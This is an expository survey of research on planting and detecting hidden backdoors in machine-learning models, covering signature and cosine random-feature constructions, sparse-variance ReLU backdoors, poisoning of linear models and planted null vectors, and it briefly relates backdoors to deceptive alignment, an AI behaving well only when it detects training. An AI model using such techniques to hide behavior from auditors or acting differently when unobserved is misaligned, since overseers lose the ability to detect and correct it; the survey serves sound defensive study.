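# How restricted a model class must be before hidden behaviors become detectable

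## What counts as detecting a hidden behavior?

Machine-learning models learn their behavior from data, and users can rarely tell by inspecting a model what it will do on every possible input. A hidden behavior is behavior that differs from what the user intends and appears only on inputs too rare for ordinary testing to find. It is a backdoor if someone planted it deliberately and knows how to activate it. A trigger is the input, or the change to an input, that activates a hidden behavior. Whether an auditor (a party who examines the model without knowing the trigger) can detect a hidden behavior depends heavily on the model class, which is the set of functions, with their written representations, from which the model comes. For example, decision trees that apply at most five yes-or-no questions to an input form one model class, and neural networks with a single hidden layer form another.

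*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or rejects each application based on the customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount. Before using it, the bank tests it on cases kept back from training and finds the accuracy it hoped for. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a slight change to any application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, always wins approval. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise refuse.

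*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a second example, in which a tax authority screens filings for fraud with a model it bought from an outside seller. The seller might keep a secret list of people whose filings the model always passes. Or the seller might design the model so that every filing has some small rewording, such as "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", that changes the verdict from fraudulent to honest. The triggers are particular inputs in the first case, while in the second, someone with the key can turn any input into a trigger by adjusting it.

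### What random testing can find

With about 18,500 random labeled cases, the bank can estimate a model's error rate to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, however large the model is and whoever built it. The bank's test therefore makes it hard for Snoogle to lie about average accuracy.

Random tests can easily miss a behavior that only rare inputs trigger, however. If a fraction *p* of ordinary inputs triggers the hidden behavior and the bank runs *N* independent random tests, the chance that every test misses it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. For a behavior that appears on one input in a billion, the chance that a million tests all miss it is e^(−0.001), or about 99.9 percent. The bank would need about 690 million tests for an even chance of finding the behavior, and about three billion for a 95 percent chance.

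The attacker chooses *p*, so it can be far smaller than one in a billion. In a simple construction from the 2022 paper, a random input sets off the backdoor with probability 2^(−*n*), where the attacker picks *n*. At *n* = 100, a bank that had run a billion tests every second since the beginning of the universe would have had roughly one chance in three thousand of setting it off. The bank cannot try every input either, because even an application form of only 100 bits can be filled in about 10^30 ways. The rarity of triggers does not protect the bank in use, because Snoogle's customers submit them on purpose.

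### Four tasks and two kinds of access

If sampling will not do, the auditor has to examine the model in some more deliberate way, and it matters what she has in her hands. With black-box access she can only query the model: she submits inputs of her choice and sees the outputs. With white-box access she has its complete description, including every weight of a neural network. (Writers on security often use the two terms for what an attacker can see. Here they describe the auditor.)

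Her goal matters just as much. "Detecting a backdoor" can mean at least three things, and a fourth task achieves much of what people want from detection without being detection.

Presence detection is deciding whether a given model contains a hidden behavior. Theorists usually formalize this as a test in which an auditor receives a model produced by either an honest training procedure or one that inserts a backdoor, and must decide which procedure produced it. Honestly trained models also behave strangely on some inputs, so finding such an input is not by itself evidence of a backdoor under this definition.

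Trigger finding means producing an input on which the hidden behavior appears. An auditor who succeeds can show the bank an altered application that the model wrongly approved.

Run-time flagging means deciding whether a given input triggers a hidden behavior. The auditor doesn't have to judge the model in advance, and she can use the suspicious input itself as a clue, which she can't do in the other tasks. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) chose to study this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* because presence detection is sometimes impossible.

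Removal means producing a clean model, or just a clean answer to one question. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) compare it to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none. Their small example is a program *P* that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of its inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses *P* to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses *P* to add the two results, which cancels the *u*. All three calls are correct about 61 percent of the time, so repeating the procedure with fresh values of *u* and taking the majority answer soon makes an error very unlikely. The procedure never reveals which sums *P* gets wrong. It does require the errors to be scattered at random. An attacker who spoiled every sum beginning with one particular *x* would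 affect only a fraction 1/*n* of the inputs and would still defeat it. Removal from a malicious model therefore takes more care and requires assumptions about the true answers that the model is supposed to approximate.

The difference between these tasks is easiest to see in a backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues build in two versions. In the simple version, the attacker divides the numbers in the input into *n* groups and adds a checksum to the network. The checksum tests whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, as specified by a secret list of *n* bits. If all *n* groups match the list, the network replaces its ordinary answer with one determined by the sign of one chosen input number. Anyone who knows the list can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. A black-box auditor will practically never find a match. A white-box auditor can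 see the checksum and read the secret list from it, so she succeeds at both presence detection and trigger finding.

The second version replaces the checksum with a digital signature. The owner of a signature scheme signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public verification key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message. The backdoored model contains only the verification key. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

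The construction does not disguise the verification routine, so the white-box auditor may well notice it, in which case presence detection succeeds. Trigger finding still fails, because producing a trigger requires forging a signature. Run-time flagging takes her almost no effort, because she can run the routine on each incoming application and stop the ones that pass. She can also remove the behavior by cutting the routine out. Even presence detection fails for the black-box auditor, because to tell the altered model from the original she would need an input on which they differ, and every such input contains a valid signature, which she cannot forge.

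An auditor can also be able to find inputs that trigger bad behavior but unable to tell whether anyone planted a backdoor. The 2022 paper describes a one-hidden-layer network, built from cosine functions, whose backdoor escapes even white-box presence detection under a cryptographic assumption. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a person without the key can still efficiently find input changes at least as effective as the planted ones. But if no efficient test separates the backdoored network from an honest one, the same search must succeed on honest networks too, so its success is not evidence of tampering.

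Hidden behaviors can also arise without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and to stop when those cues are missing. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. In their formal setting, the trigger is chosen at random and the attacker must work with it, whereas nothing in ordinary training chooses a trigger at random. A proof of safety against planted triggers therefore does not automatically cover behavior that training produces unintentionally. Results showing that planted backdoors can be undetectable do not automatically carry over either, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic disguise an attacker would build deliberately, and the auditor may have the system's whole training record.

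### What the word "undetectable" rests on

Most of the impossibility results in this field concern efficient auditors. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. At *n* = 100, *n*² steps is 10,000, while 2^*n* steps is about 10^30. The definition concerns only how running time grows, so a procedure with *n*^20 steps counts as efficient although nobody could run it at *n* = 100. For the same reason, a theorem about efficient auditors does not by itself establish how large a particular network must be before its backdoor is safe from a particular auditor.

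Two sources of models, say honest training and backdoored training, are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test separates them noticeably better than guessing. In symbols, for every efficient test *A* that answers 0 or 1,

|Pr[*A*(honest model) = 1] − Pr[*A*(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*),

where negl(*n*) stands for a quantity that eventually falls below 1/*p*(*n*) for every polynomial *p*. A backdoor with this property is computationally undetectable. If *A* may read the model's description the guarantee is a white-box one, and if *A* may only send queries it is a black-box one.

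A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the two sources produce nearly the same distribution of models, so that no test can reliably tell them apart, whatever its computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues achieve this for a class of deep networks. An auditor with unlimited computing power could still find the trigger in such a network by exhaustive search, but she could not conclude from it that anyone had tampered with the model.

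Results about efficient auditors nearly always rest on a hardness assumption, because nobody has yet proved that the problems used in cryptography are hard. A typical theorem shows that if an efficient auditor could detect the backdoor, that auditor could be used to efficiently solve a problem that experts believe has no efficient solution. How much an attacker can rely on the theorem depends on which problem it uses.

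The weakest assumption in common use is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs; multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any one-way function, so the signature backdoor needs no stronger assumption. They can also build pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient observer can tell from a table of random values without the secret key.

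Other results depend on particular lattice problems being hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, consisting of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. One lattice problem is to estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in the grid, and another is to find a full set of independent short vectors. Both are easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions every known method is too slow to be practical. The 2022 paper assumes that at least one of the two is too hard for any efficient algorithm, including quantum ones. As Bogdanov and colleagues observe, cryptographers scrutinized assumptions of this kind at length while standardizing encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If the assumption turned out to be false, the proofs of undetectability would no longer hold, but someone would still have to design a detector.

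In learning theory, a model class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a single efficient algorithm can take random labeled examples of any function in the class, under any distribution of inputs, and with high probability output a hypothesis that errs on at most a small fraction of inputs. The user chooses the error fraction and the probability of success, and the running time may grow only polynomially as these requirements get stricter. The guarantee covers average error, so the hypothesis may be wrong on a few rare inputs, which is where a hidden behavior appears. Learnability still helps an auditor, because if she can relearn the model from random examples, most of which the backdoor doesn't affect, she can check suspicious answers against the relearned version.

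### Restricting the model class

A signature-based backdoor requires a model that can check signatures. Neural networks in general can do this, because for any Boolean circuit whose gates each take a bounded number of inputs, there is a network of the same depth that computes the same function. The bank could therefore ask for a model from a weaker class, and if that class is too weak to hide anything, the bank doesn't need a clever auditor.

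Suppose the bank insists on a single linear score and approves a loan when income minus a quarter of the requested amount is at least $20,000. Changing the last two digits of the amount moves the score by less than $25, so Snoogle's service could help only applicants who are already within $25 of the cutoff. A decision tree with at most five yes-or-no questions per applicant has at most 32 possible outcomes, and an auditor can read through all of them in an afternoon. For the many model classes between these and unrestricted circuits, whether detection is feasible may well depend on which of the four tasks is meant. Christiano and colleagues show, for example, that when inputs are uniformly random, run-time flagging is quick even for decision trees far too big to read. They also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, it is infeasible for circuits of polynomial size.

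Restricting the model class can reduce accuracy. Whether people repay loans may depend on their circumstances in ways that no linear score or small tree can express, and the flexibility that lets a network capture such patterns also lets it contain a signature check. Suppose a network decides 90 percent of cases correctly and the best readable tree 88 percent. Over a million applications, the tree makes 20,000 more mistakes, whether or not Snoogle ever planted anything. How much accuracy the bank has to give up will depend partly on the task. If it only has to stop altered applications as they arrive, it may be able to accept a richer model class than if it must certify the model as clean before signing the contract.

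## How can a network with one hidden layer hide a trigger?

A bank cannot rule out a backdoor by requiring a neural network with a single hidden layer, even if it allows training only in the output layer, so that everything the model learns from data sits in one linear score. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that, under a cryptographic assumption, a seller who controls the hidden layer's random weights can plant a backdoor that no efficient white-box auditor can detect. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one adds no parts to the network. Only the hidden layer's weights differ from honestly generated ones, and they look random.

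The full proof is for a network whose hidden layer computes cosines. A similar construction works for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are common in practical networks, but it requires a different assumption.

### One shift that reverses every cosine

The cosine network comes from a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It classifies an input *x*, a list of *d* numbers, by the formula

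h(x) = sign(w · cos(2π(Gx + b))).

*G* is a table with *m* rows and *d* columns. The trainer draws each entry of *G* independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each of the *m* entries of *b* uniformly between 0 and 1. Each row *g*ᵢ, together with its *b*ᵢ, defines one feature, cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)), where *g*ᵢ·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The trainer then keeps *G* and *b* fixed and learns only *w*, the list of *m* output weights, using any method for fitting a linear classifier. The network can still learn complicated boundaries, because with enough random features it approximates a method that classifies each input by its similarity to the training examples.

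The backdoor depends on an elementary property of the cosine. Adding a whole number of turns to an angle leaves its cosine unchanged, and adding half a turn reverses the sign. Suppose there is a secret list of numbers *s* for which every product *g*ᵢ·*s* equals a whole number plus one half, *k*ᵢ + ½, where *k*ᵢ may differ from row to row. Adding *s* to the input then gives

cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + s) + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) + 2πkᵢ + π) = −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

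Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum changes sign too, whatever the weights are. The seller can therefore train *w* honestly. Adding *s* to an application reverses the decision, whether it was an approval or a rejection.

For an honestly drawn *G* with many more rows than columns, such an *s* almost certainly doesn't exist. If *s* has length 1 or more (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the fractional parts of the products *g*ᵢ·*s* spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The attacker therefore chooses *s* first and then draws rows to fit it. These rows lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of *s* and are normally distributed in every perpendicular direction. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If *s* has length 20, the layers are one twentieth of a unit apart, and about 80 of them fit within two standard deviations of the center.

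The layers have some thickness, so the reversal is only approximate. Suppose a network has a million features and every *g*ᵢ·*s* lies within one millionth of a half-integer. Each feature then misses an exact reversal by at most 2π millionths. If the vector of output weights has length 1, these errors add up to at most √1,000,000 × 2π × 10^(−6), or about 0.006, and the verdict flips on every input whose score is further than that from zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the trained network's scores are at least some such distance from zero. If that holds for only some inputs, their proof covers those inputs.

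The key can also be sparse, with most of its entries zero. For any constant *c*, the attacker can choose a key *s* with at most *d*^(1/*c*) nonzero entries and length 2*d*^(1/(2*c*)). For inputs of 10,000 numbers and *c* = 2, the key changes at most 100 of the numbers and has length 20.

### Why an auditor cannot see the layers

An auditor looking for structure in *G* would find nothing in the averages and variances, which are the natural first things to check. Along the secret direction, the layered distribution has mean 0, like the honest one, and for a key of length 20 its variance differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Backdoor detectors that search for directions of unusual variance will therefore miss the secret direction.

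If the auditor guessed *s*, she could confirm it immediately by multiplying it with each row and seeing that every product is a half-integer. But even a guess one unit away from *s*, which has length 20, produces fractional parts that look evenly spread. She gets no sign that she is close, so she cannot improve a bad guess step by step.

Continuous learning with errors (CLWE) turns this difficulty into a precise problem. A solver receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a list of standard normal numbers and *z* is a number between 0 and 1. In one case *z* is uniformly random and has nothing to do with *y*. In the other case

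z = y·s + e, keeping only the fractional part,

where *s* is a fixed secret and *e* is a small normally distributed error. The solver must decide which case holds.

We can get from CLWE to the layered rows by keeping only the pairs whose *z* is close to ½ and then discarding the *z*. If *z* was random, the remaining lists *y* are still ordinary normal vectors. If *z* came from *s*, their products with *s* lie near half-integers, as they do for the rows of a doctored *G*. Anyone who could efficiently tell layered rows from normal ones could therefore solve CLWE.

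The last step extends the argument from rows to whole networks. Suppose an efficient auditor could tell backdoored networks from honest ones. Then someone with a batch of rows of unknown origin could use them as *G*, draw *b*, train *w* on the data in the usual way and give the auditor the resulting network. Normal rows give exactly an honest network and layered rows give exactly a backdoored one, so the auditor's verdict would reveal which kind of rows they were, and that would solve CLWE. The training data and the output weights cannot help the auditor, because the person who built the network produced or obtained them without knowing *s*.

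If the key is sparse, the attacker only needs layered vectors as long as the number of nonzero entries, and he fills the remaining columns with fresh normal numbers. A sparse key therefore provides less security. In the example above, security depends on a CLWE problem in 100 dimensions, although the network's inputs have 10,000. The theorem permits this because it ignores polynomial differences in size, but a real attacker would have to take them into account. A loan form with five fields would have far too few dimensions to be secure.

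Confidence that CLWE is hard comes from a 2021 proof by Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. Their proof needs a secret of length at least twice the square root of its dimension, which is why a key with 100 nonzero entries has length 20. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a later proof that starts from the older learning-with-errors problem and needs only classical lattice assumptions. In September 2026, Collins and colleagues found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean networks in tests at small dimensions, but they did not reproduce the hardness reduction.

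### A sparse direction with extra variance

The honest hidden layer again has rows *g*ᵢ of independent standard normal numbers, and each unit applies a ReLU, computing max(0, *g*ᵢ·*x*) on input *x*. This time the attacker picks a secret direction *v* with only a few nonzero entries and draws rows with slightly more variance along *v* (1 + θ) than along other directions (1).

The extra variance raises the average activation because a ReLU cuts off negative values. If its input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With θ = 0.4, an input pointing along *v* produces activations about 18 percent higher on average than an equally long input in an ordinary direction. Someone who knows *v* can therefore move an input along it to raise the value that reaches the output layer. This shifts the value in one direction, whereas the cosine key reverses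 the network's original classification.

Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, would expose *v* if the extra variance were large. But suppose θ = 0.4, *v* has 20 equal nonzero entries, and the auditor has 10,000 rows of 10,000 numbers. Even without the extra variance, the direction of greatest variance in the sample would show a variance of about 4 by chance, so a variance of 1.4 along *v* doesn't stand out. Checking one column at a time doesn't work either. Each affected column has variance 1.02, and an estimate from 10,000 rows has a typical error of about 0.014, so many of the 9,980 unaffected columns will have higher estimated variances than the affected ones.

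If she knew that *v* had 20 nonzero entries, she could examine every set of 20 columns. Chance would not produce a variance of 1.4 in so small a set. But there are about 4 × 10^61 such sets, too many to check. Detecting or finding a sparse direction of raised variance is the sparse principal component problem. The construction relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can do this for suitable sizes of θ and *v*. The argument for extending this from rows to networks is the same as before.

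The evidence for this assumption is weaker than for CLWE. An efficient method for solving random CLWE problems would let a quantum computer solve even the hardest lattice problems. Sparse principal component analysis has no comparable guarantee. In 2013, Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet tied its difficulty to that of planted clique, another problem about random instances. In planted clique, each pair among *n* people know each other with probability one half. Someone may then have introduced all the members of a chosen group to one another, and the solver must decide whether that happened.

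Researchers know of no efficient algorithm for planted clique when the group is much smaller than √*n*, but they have not shown that its random instances are as hard as its worst ones. The problem is also not exponentially hard. Chance rarely produces a group of mutual acquaintances larger than about 2 log₂ *n*, so a solver can check all groups slightly larger than that in roughly *n*^(2 log₂ *n*) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Assuming that planted clique is hard therefore supports a claim about polynomial-time auditors, but not the exponential security that cryptographers hope for from lattices.

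### What the attacker has to tamper with

In the cosine construction, the seller runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and alters only the random draw that produces *G*. The guarantee holds for any distribution of data and any efficient way of training the output layer *w* that keeps scores away from zero. It also holds when the auditor sees the training data and the supposedly random numbers along with the finished network.

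A seller can use cryptographic methods to prove that he ran a given computation correctly, but such a proof would not expose this backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. The bank could supply those numbers itself, or several parties could generate them jointly so that one honest participant is enough to keep them random. The bank would then not need to detect anything in *G*. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that this remedy helps mainly when the bank already knows which algorithm it wants and is only buying computing power, since a seller hired for his expertise also chooses the procedure.

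The comparison in the theorem also depends on knowing the exact distribution of an honest hidden layer's weights. In a random-feature network, they are independent standard normal numbers, so the attacker knows what he has to imitate and "undetectable" has a definite meaning. In an ordinary network, training adjusts the hidden weights too, and nobody has a simple description of the resulting distribution.

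An attacker could still begin ordinary training from doctored random weights. The backdoor would remain undetectable, because training is efficient, and an auditor who could detect the backdoor afterward could also detect it in the initial rows by running the training herself. But the key might stop working. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a row has length about 100, and changing it by 1.25 percent in a random direction typically moves *g*ᵢ·*s* by about a quarter, which is enough that the shift no longer reverses the feature. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

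Bogdanov and colleagues note that two papers from May 2026 claim results for networks closer to those used in practice. Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues claim that a backdoor in pre-trained image classifiers is computationally undetectable under a sparse-principal-component assumption. In the other paper's experiments, a backdoor in modern image classifiers withstood several defenses that users apply after training.

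### An outsider can do better than the key

Ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples, inputs they misclassify after a small change, and anyone may be able to find these. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that finding a planted example requires the backdoor key. They add that the planted change has size about *d*^ε for some small ε, far smaller than the roughly √*d* that natural adversarial examples need.

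This advantage does not exist for the cosine network. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor by comparing what its owner can achieve with what the best efficient outsider can achieve. A strength above 1 means the owner can do better. They report a strength below 1 for the CLWE construction, meaning that an outsider's best adversarial examples are stronger than those made with the key. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and give no proof.

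The formula makes the claim easy to believe, though Christ and Gunn may have had a different argument in mind. Adding 1 to a single entry of *x* moves each feature's angle by a standard normal number of turns. The fractional part of that number is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the new features have almost no relation to the old ones. Unless the altered input happens to resemble a training example, its score has close to an even chance of changing sign. An outsider who tries this on ten entries, one at a time, can expect about five reversals, each from changing one number by 1, whereas the key in the earlier example changes 100 numbers and has length 20.

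General results show that typical inputs lie within about √*d* of the boundary of any nontrivial classifier. That distance is an upper limit, so it does not prevent a particular classifier from being far more fragile.

The correction doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, which compares two ways of drawing rows and doesn't rely on the claim that the key is stronger than other attacks. But it does make the question of whether anyone tampered with *G* less important to the bank. Even if the bank had a certificate that nobody had, anyone holding a copy of the model could still fool it.

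The key still has some practical value because it is the same shift for every input, and using it requires neither a copy of the network nor a search. Snoogle's customers, who cannot see the bank's model, could add *s* to their own figures. An outsider with neither the key nor access to the model would have to submit altered applications and wait for the answers.

But a fixed shift is also easy to expose. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can reuse the key on other inputs. An auditor can also use such a pair to test the network. If the bank has kept a customer's rejected application and receives the "cleaned" version a week later, the auditor can subtract one from the other and multiply the difference by the rows of *G*. If *G* had a million rows and had been sampled honestly, the chance that every product falls within 0.01 of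 a half-integer would be 0.02 to the power of one million. One such pair therefore makes it easy to detect that a backdoor is present, which was infeasible from the weights alone.

The correction also weakens an argument about certifying robustness. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a training algorithm that always produces classifiers without adversarial examples. If someone could undetectably backdoor that algorithm, no efficient test could distinguish its safe classifiers from ones in which every input has an adversarial example. The reasoning is sound, but the cosine network is not an example of it, because the honestly trained network is already vulnerable to small input changes. Training *w* with a method that guarantees robustness doesn't change this, because the method protects the linear score only against small changes in the features, and a small change in *x* can alter the features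 completely.

A key that gives its owner a real advantage over outsiders therefore has to come from another construction. The signature backdoor provides such a key but leaves its verification routine visible. Bogdanov and colleagues designed their statistically undetectable backdoor to give the key holder this advantage while leaving almost nothing in the weights for an auditor to find.

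## Do hidden triggers in linear models show up in the weights?

In the cosine network, the bank could not trust the random layer underneath the linear score. If it drops that layer and applies the linear score directly to the figures on the application form, it can calculate from the weights alone how far any permitted change could move the score.

A linear score multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the products: w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A bank that uses such a score approves an application if the score exceeds a cutoff. If an applicant changes the features by amounts Δ₁, …, Δₙ, the score changes by w·Δ, whatever the features were before. A change that adds 2 to one applicant's score therefore adds 2 to every applicant's score, with no exceptions for rare inputs.

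### The largest change an alteration can cause

Suppose each feature may move by at most *r*. Feature *i* has the greatest effect when it moves by the full *r* in the direction that raises the score, which adds *r*|*w*ᵢ|. The largest possible change is therefore

r(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the limit *r* applies instead to the total distance moved (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the customer does best by moving along *w*, which changes the score by *r* times the Euclidean norm of *w*, √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). If the customer may change only *k* features, each to any value in its permitted range, the auditor finds the largest possible change in score by multiplying each |*w*ᵢ| by the width of that feature's range and adding the *k* largest products.

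*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that when the overall size of a change to the input is limited, the worst error on any example equals the ordinary error plus the size limit times a matching norm of the weights. The matching norm is the sum of absolute weights if the limit applies to each feature, and the Euclidean norm if it applies to total distance (*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, 2023). These values are exact, and a computer can calculate them for a million weights in well under a second. The calculation also gives the auditor the change that causes the worst error, so it solves trigger finding.

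Whether a person could spot the weakness by reading the weights depends on how many weights there are. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, Snoogle needs a weight of at least 2 on a feature to move the score by 2 through that feature alone. Anyone who reads a short list of weights will see it.

Suppose a score instead has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. A customer who moves every feature by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score gains 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 256 brightness levels in a grayscale image. No single weight stands out, but the auditor can add up the absolute weights to get 100, then multiply by 0.02 to get the same 2.0. An auditor who tested with random noise would miss the problem, because random changes of 0.02 up or down mostly cancel and typically move the score by only 0.02.

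Honestly trained models have this weakness too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used the same sum to argue that a plain linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, since many tiny changes add up to a large one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes a similar argument using the distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is |*w*·*x*| divided by the norm of *w*. If *w* points in a random direction and there are *n* features, that distance is typically about 1/√*n* of the length of *x*, or one percent for 10,000 features.

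The audit therefore reveals the weakness but not whether anyone intended it. Snoogle may have chosen the signs of the 10,000 weights to match a secret pattern, or the signs may have come from the training data. The formula gives 2.0 either way. The secret pattern gives Snoogle little advantage, however, because anyone with a copy of the model can read the best alteration from the signs of the weights.

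The bank must also judge whether a large effect is wrong. A large weight on income is not a flaw if income should decide the outcome. A change to the input is adversarial only if it changes the model's decision but not the correct one, and the weights contain no information about the correct decision.

### Weight where the data never go

Some weights have no net effect on ordinary inputs. Suppose the loan form asks for income on two pages, and honest applicants always enter the same figure on both. If the first entry has a weight of +50 and the second a weight of −50, the two cancel on every real application the bank tests. A customer who raises only the first entry by 0.04 adds 2.0 to their score.

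Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, showed how an attacker can create such weights by adding examples to the training data. The attacker takes ordinary examples of one class, adds the same shift to each, and labels them as the other class. If ordinary inputs occupy only *s* of the *n* available dimensions, the attacker can choose a shift perpendicular to all of them. A learner that minimizes training error can then fit both the ordinary and the shifted examples. The number of examples the attacker must add does not depend on the size of the clean training set, so they can make up a tiny fraction of the total. If *n* is large enough compared with *s*, a random shift works, so the attacker does not need to know what the data look like.

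Manoj and Blum measure this freedom by memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a model class can assign any labels without changing its labels on ordinary inputs. For linear classifiers on data that fill *s* of *n* dimensions, the capacity is at least *n* − *s*. They prove that the attack is possible if the capacity, counted over the shifts available to the attacker, is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. It is zero, for example, for linear classifiers through the origin when ordinary inputs cover every part of a solid convex region and no other inputs are allowed. But the definition requires unchanged labels on essentially all ordinary inputs, so a capacity of zero does not rule out an attack that misclassifies one ordinary input in a million.

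An auditor with representative data can look for unused weight. She splits *w* into a part within the subspace the data span and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds nothing to the score of any ordinary input, so she can delete it without changing ordinary verdicts. In the income example, this would remove the +50 and −50. Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so in practice she would look for directions where the weight is large but the data hardly vary.

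A perpendicular part can arise without tampering. Gradient descent moves the weights of a linear model only along combinations of the training examples, so if the starting weights are random, any part of them perpendicular to the data survives training. Deleting the perpendicular part is safe only if the auditor's data cover everyone who may legitimately apply.

If she also has the training set, training a classifier on it can expose the attack. Manoj and Blum consider data that a linear classifier can separate with a gap on either side of the boundary, and shifts no longer than that gap. With enough poisoned examples, no linear classifier can fit the whole training set and keep the gap, so failure to do so is a warning sign of poisoning. When they trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits to withstand small changes to the images, the training loss rose with the fraction of poisoned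 examples.

### Large changes that leave the score alone

A hidden behavior can be a small input change that moves the score a lot, or a large input change that barely moves it. The formulas limit only the first kind. A linear model's weights directly give the small change with the largest effect, so such a change cannot be hidden. A large change with almost no effect can still be hidden if the inputs must be whole numbers.

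This matters when a system uses a model's output to decide whether two inputs match. Suppose the tax authority compresses each filing into a few numbers and looks for filings whose numbers are close to those of a known fraud. Someone who can produce a very different filing with the same numbers as the fraud can make an innocent filing look fraudulent.

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues showed that a seller can plant this ability in a random linear map. The map is a table *A* of standard normal numbers with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is much smaller than *n*, and each row computes one linear score. Analysts use such maps to compress data because they roughly preserve the distances between points chosen in advance (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). The seller generates *A* together with a secret list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, so that every row's product with *z* is at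 most about √*n*/2^(*n*/*m*). Without this planting, the product would typically be about √*n*. With 1,000 columns and 50 rows, the planted products are about a million times smaller.

Adding the key *z* to any input *x* changes every entry of *x* by 1 but leaves all *m* outputs nearly the same, because *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* and *Az* is almost zero.

### Why whole numbers make the vector hard to find

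If fractions were allowed, anyone could find a change with no effect. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two features, raising the first feature by 0.3 and lowering the second by 0.7 leaves the score unchanged. For any table with more columns than rows, Gaussian elimination quickly finds null vectors, which are changes that don't affect any output.

*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the problem is hard only when the input's entries are limited in both size and precision. If the entries must be small but can be fractions, an outsider can shrink a null vector until it fits. If they must be whole numbers but can be huge, the outsider can multiply a null vector by a very large factor and round it, and the rounding errors hardly matter. Neither method works if the entries must be whole numbers between −*B* and *B*. Rounding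 a null vector then reduces the output, relative to the length of the input, by a factor of only about *B*, up to logarithms, which for *B* = 1 is hardly better than a random guess.

Much better vectors exist. With ten times as many columns as rows and *B* = 1, the best one shrinks the output by a factor of about 3^10, or 59,000. The best efficient method in the 2025 paper achieves a factor of about √10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also proves that, if standard lattice problems are hard, no efficient method can achieve a factor much larger than *B*√*n*.

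The proof builds on a technique from *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025). They start from an arbitrary lattice and draw Gaussian vectors so widely spread that their positions within the lattice's repeating cell are almost uniform. Those positions form the columns of a random table. If a solver finds a ±1 combination of the columns that nearly cancels, the same combination of the Gaussian vectors lies close to a lattice point, and that point gives a shorter lattice vector than the ones they started with. The coefficients must be whole numbers because a fractional combination of lattice points need not be a lattice point. The argument also requires *n* to be polynomially larger than *m*, and they leave open the case where *n* is a fixed multiple of *m*.

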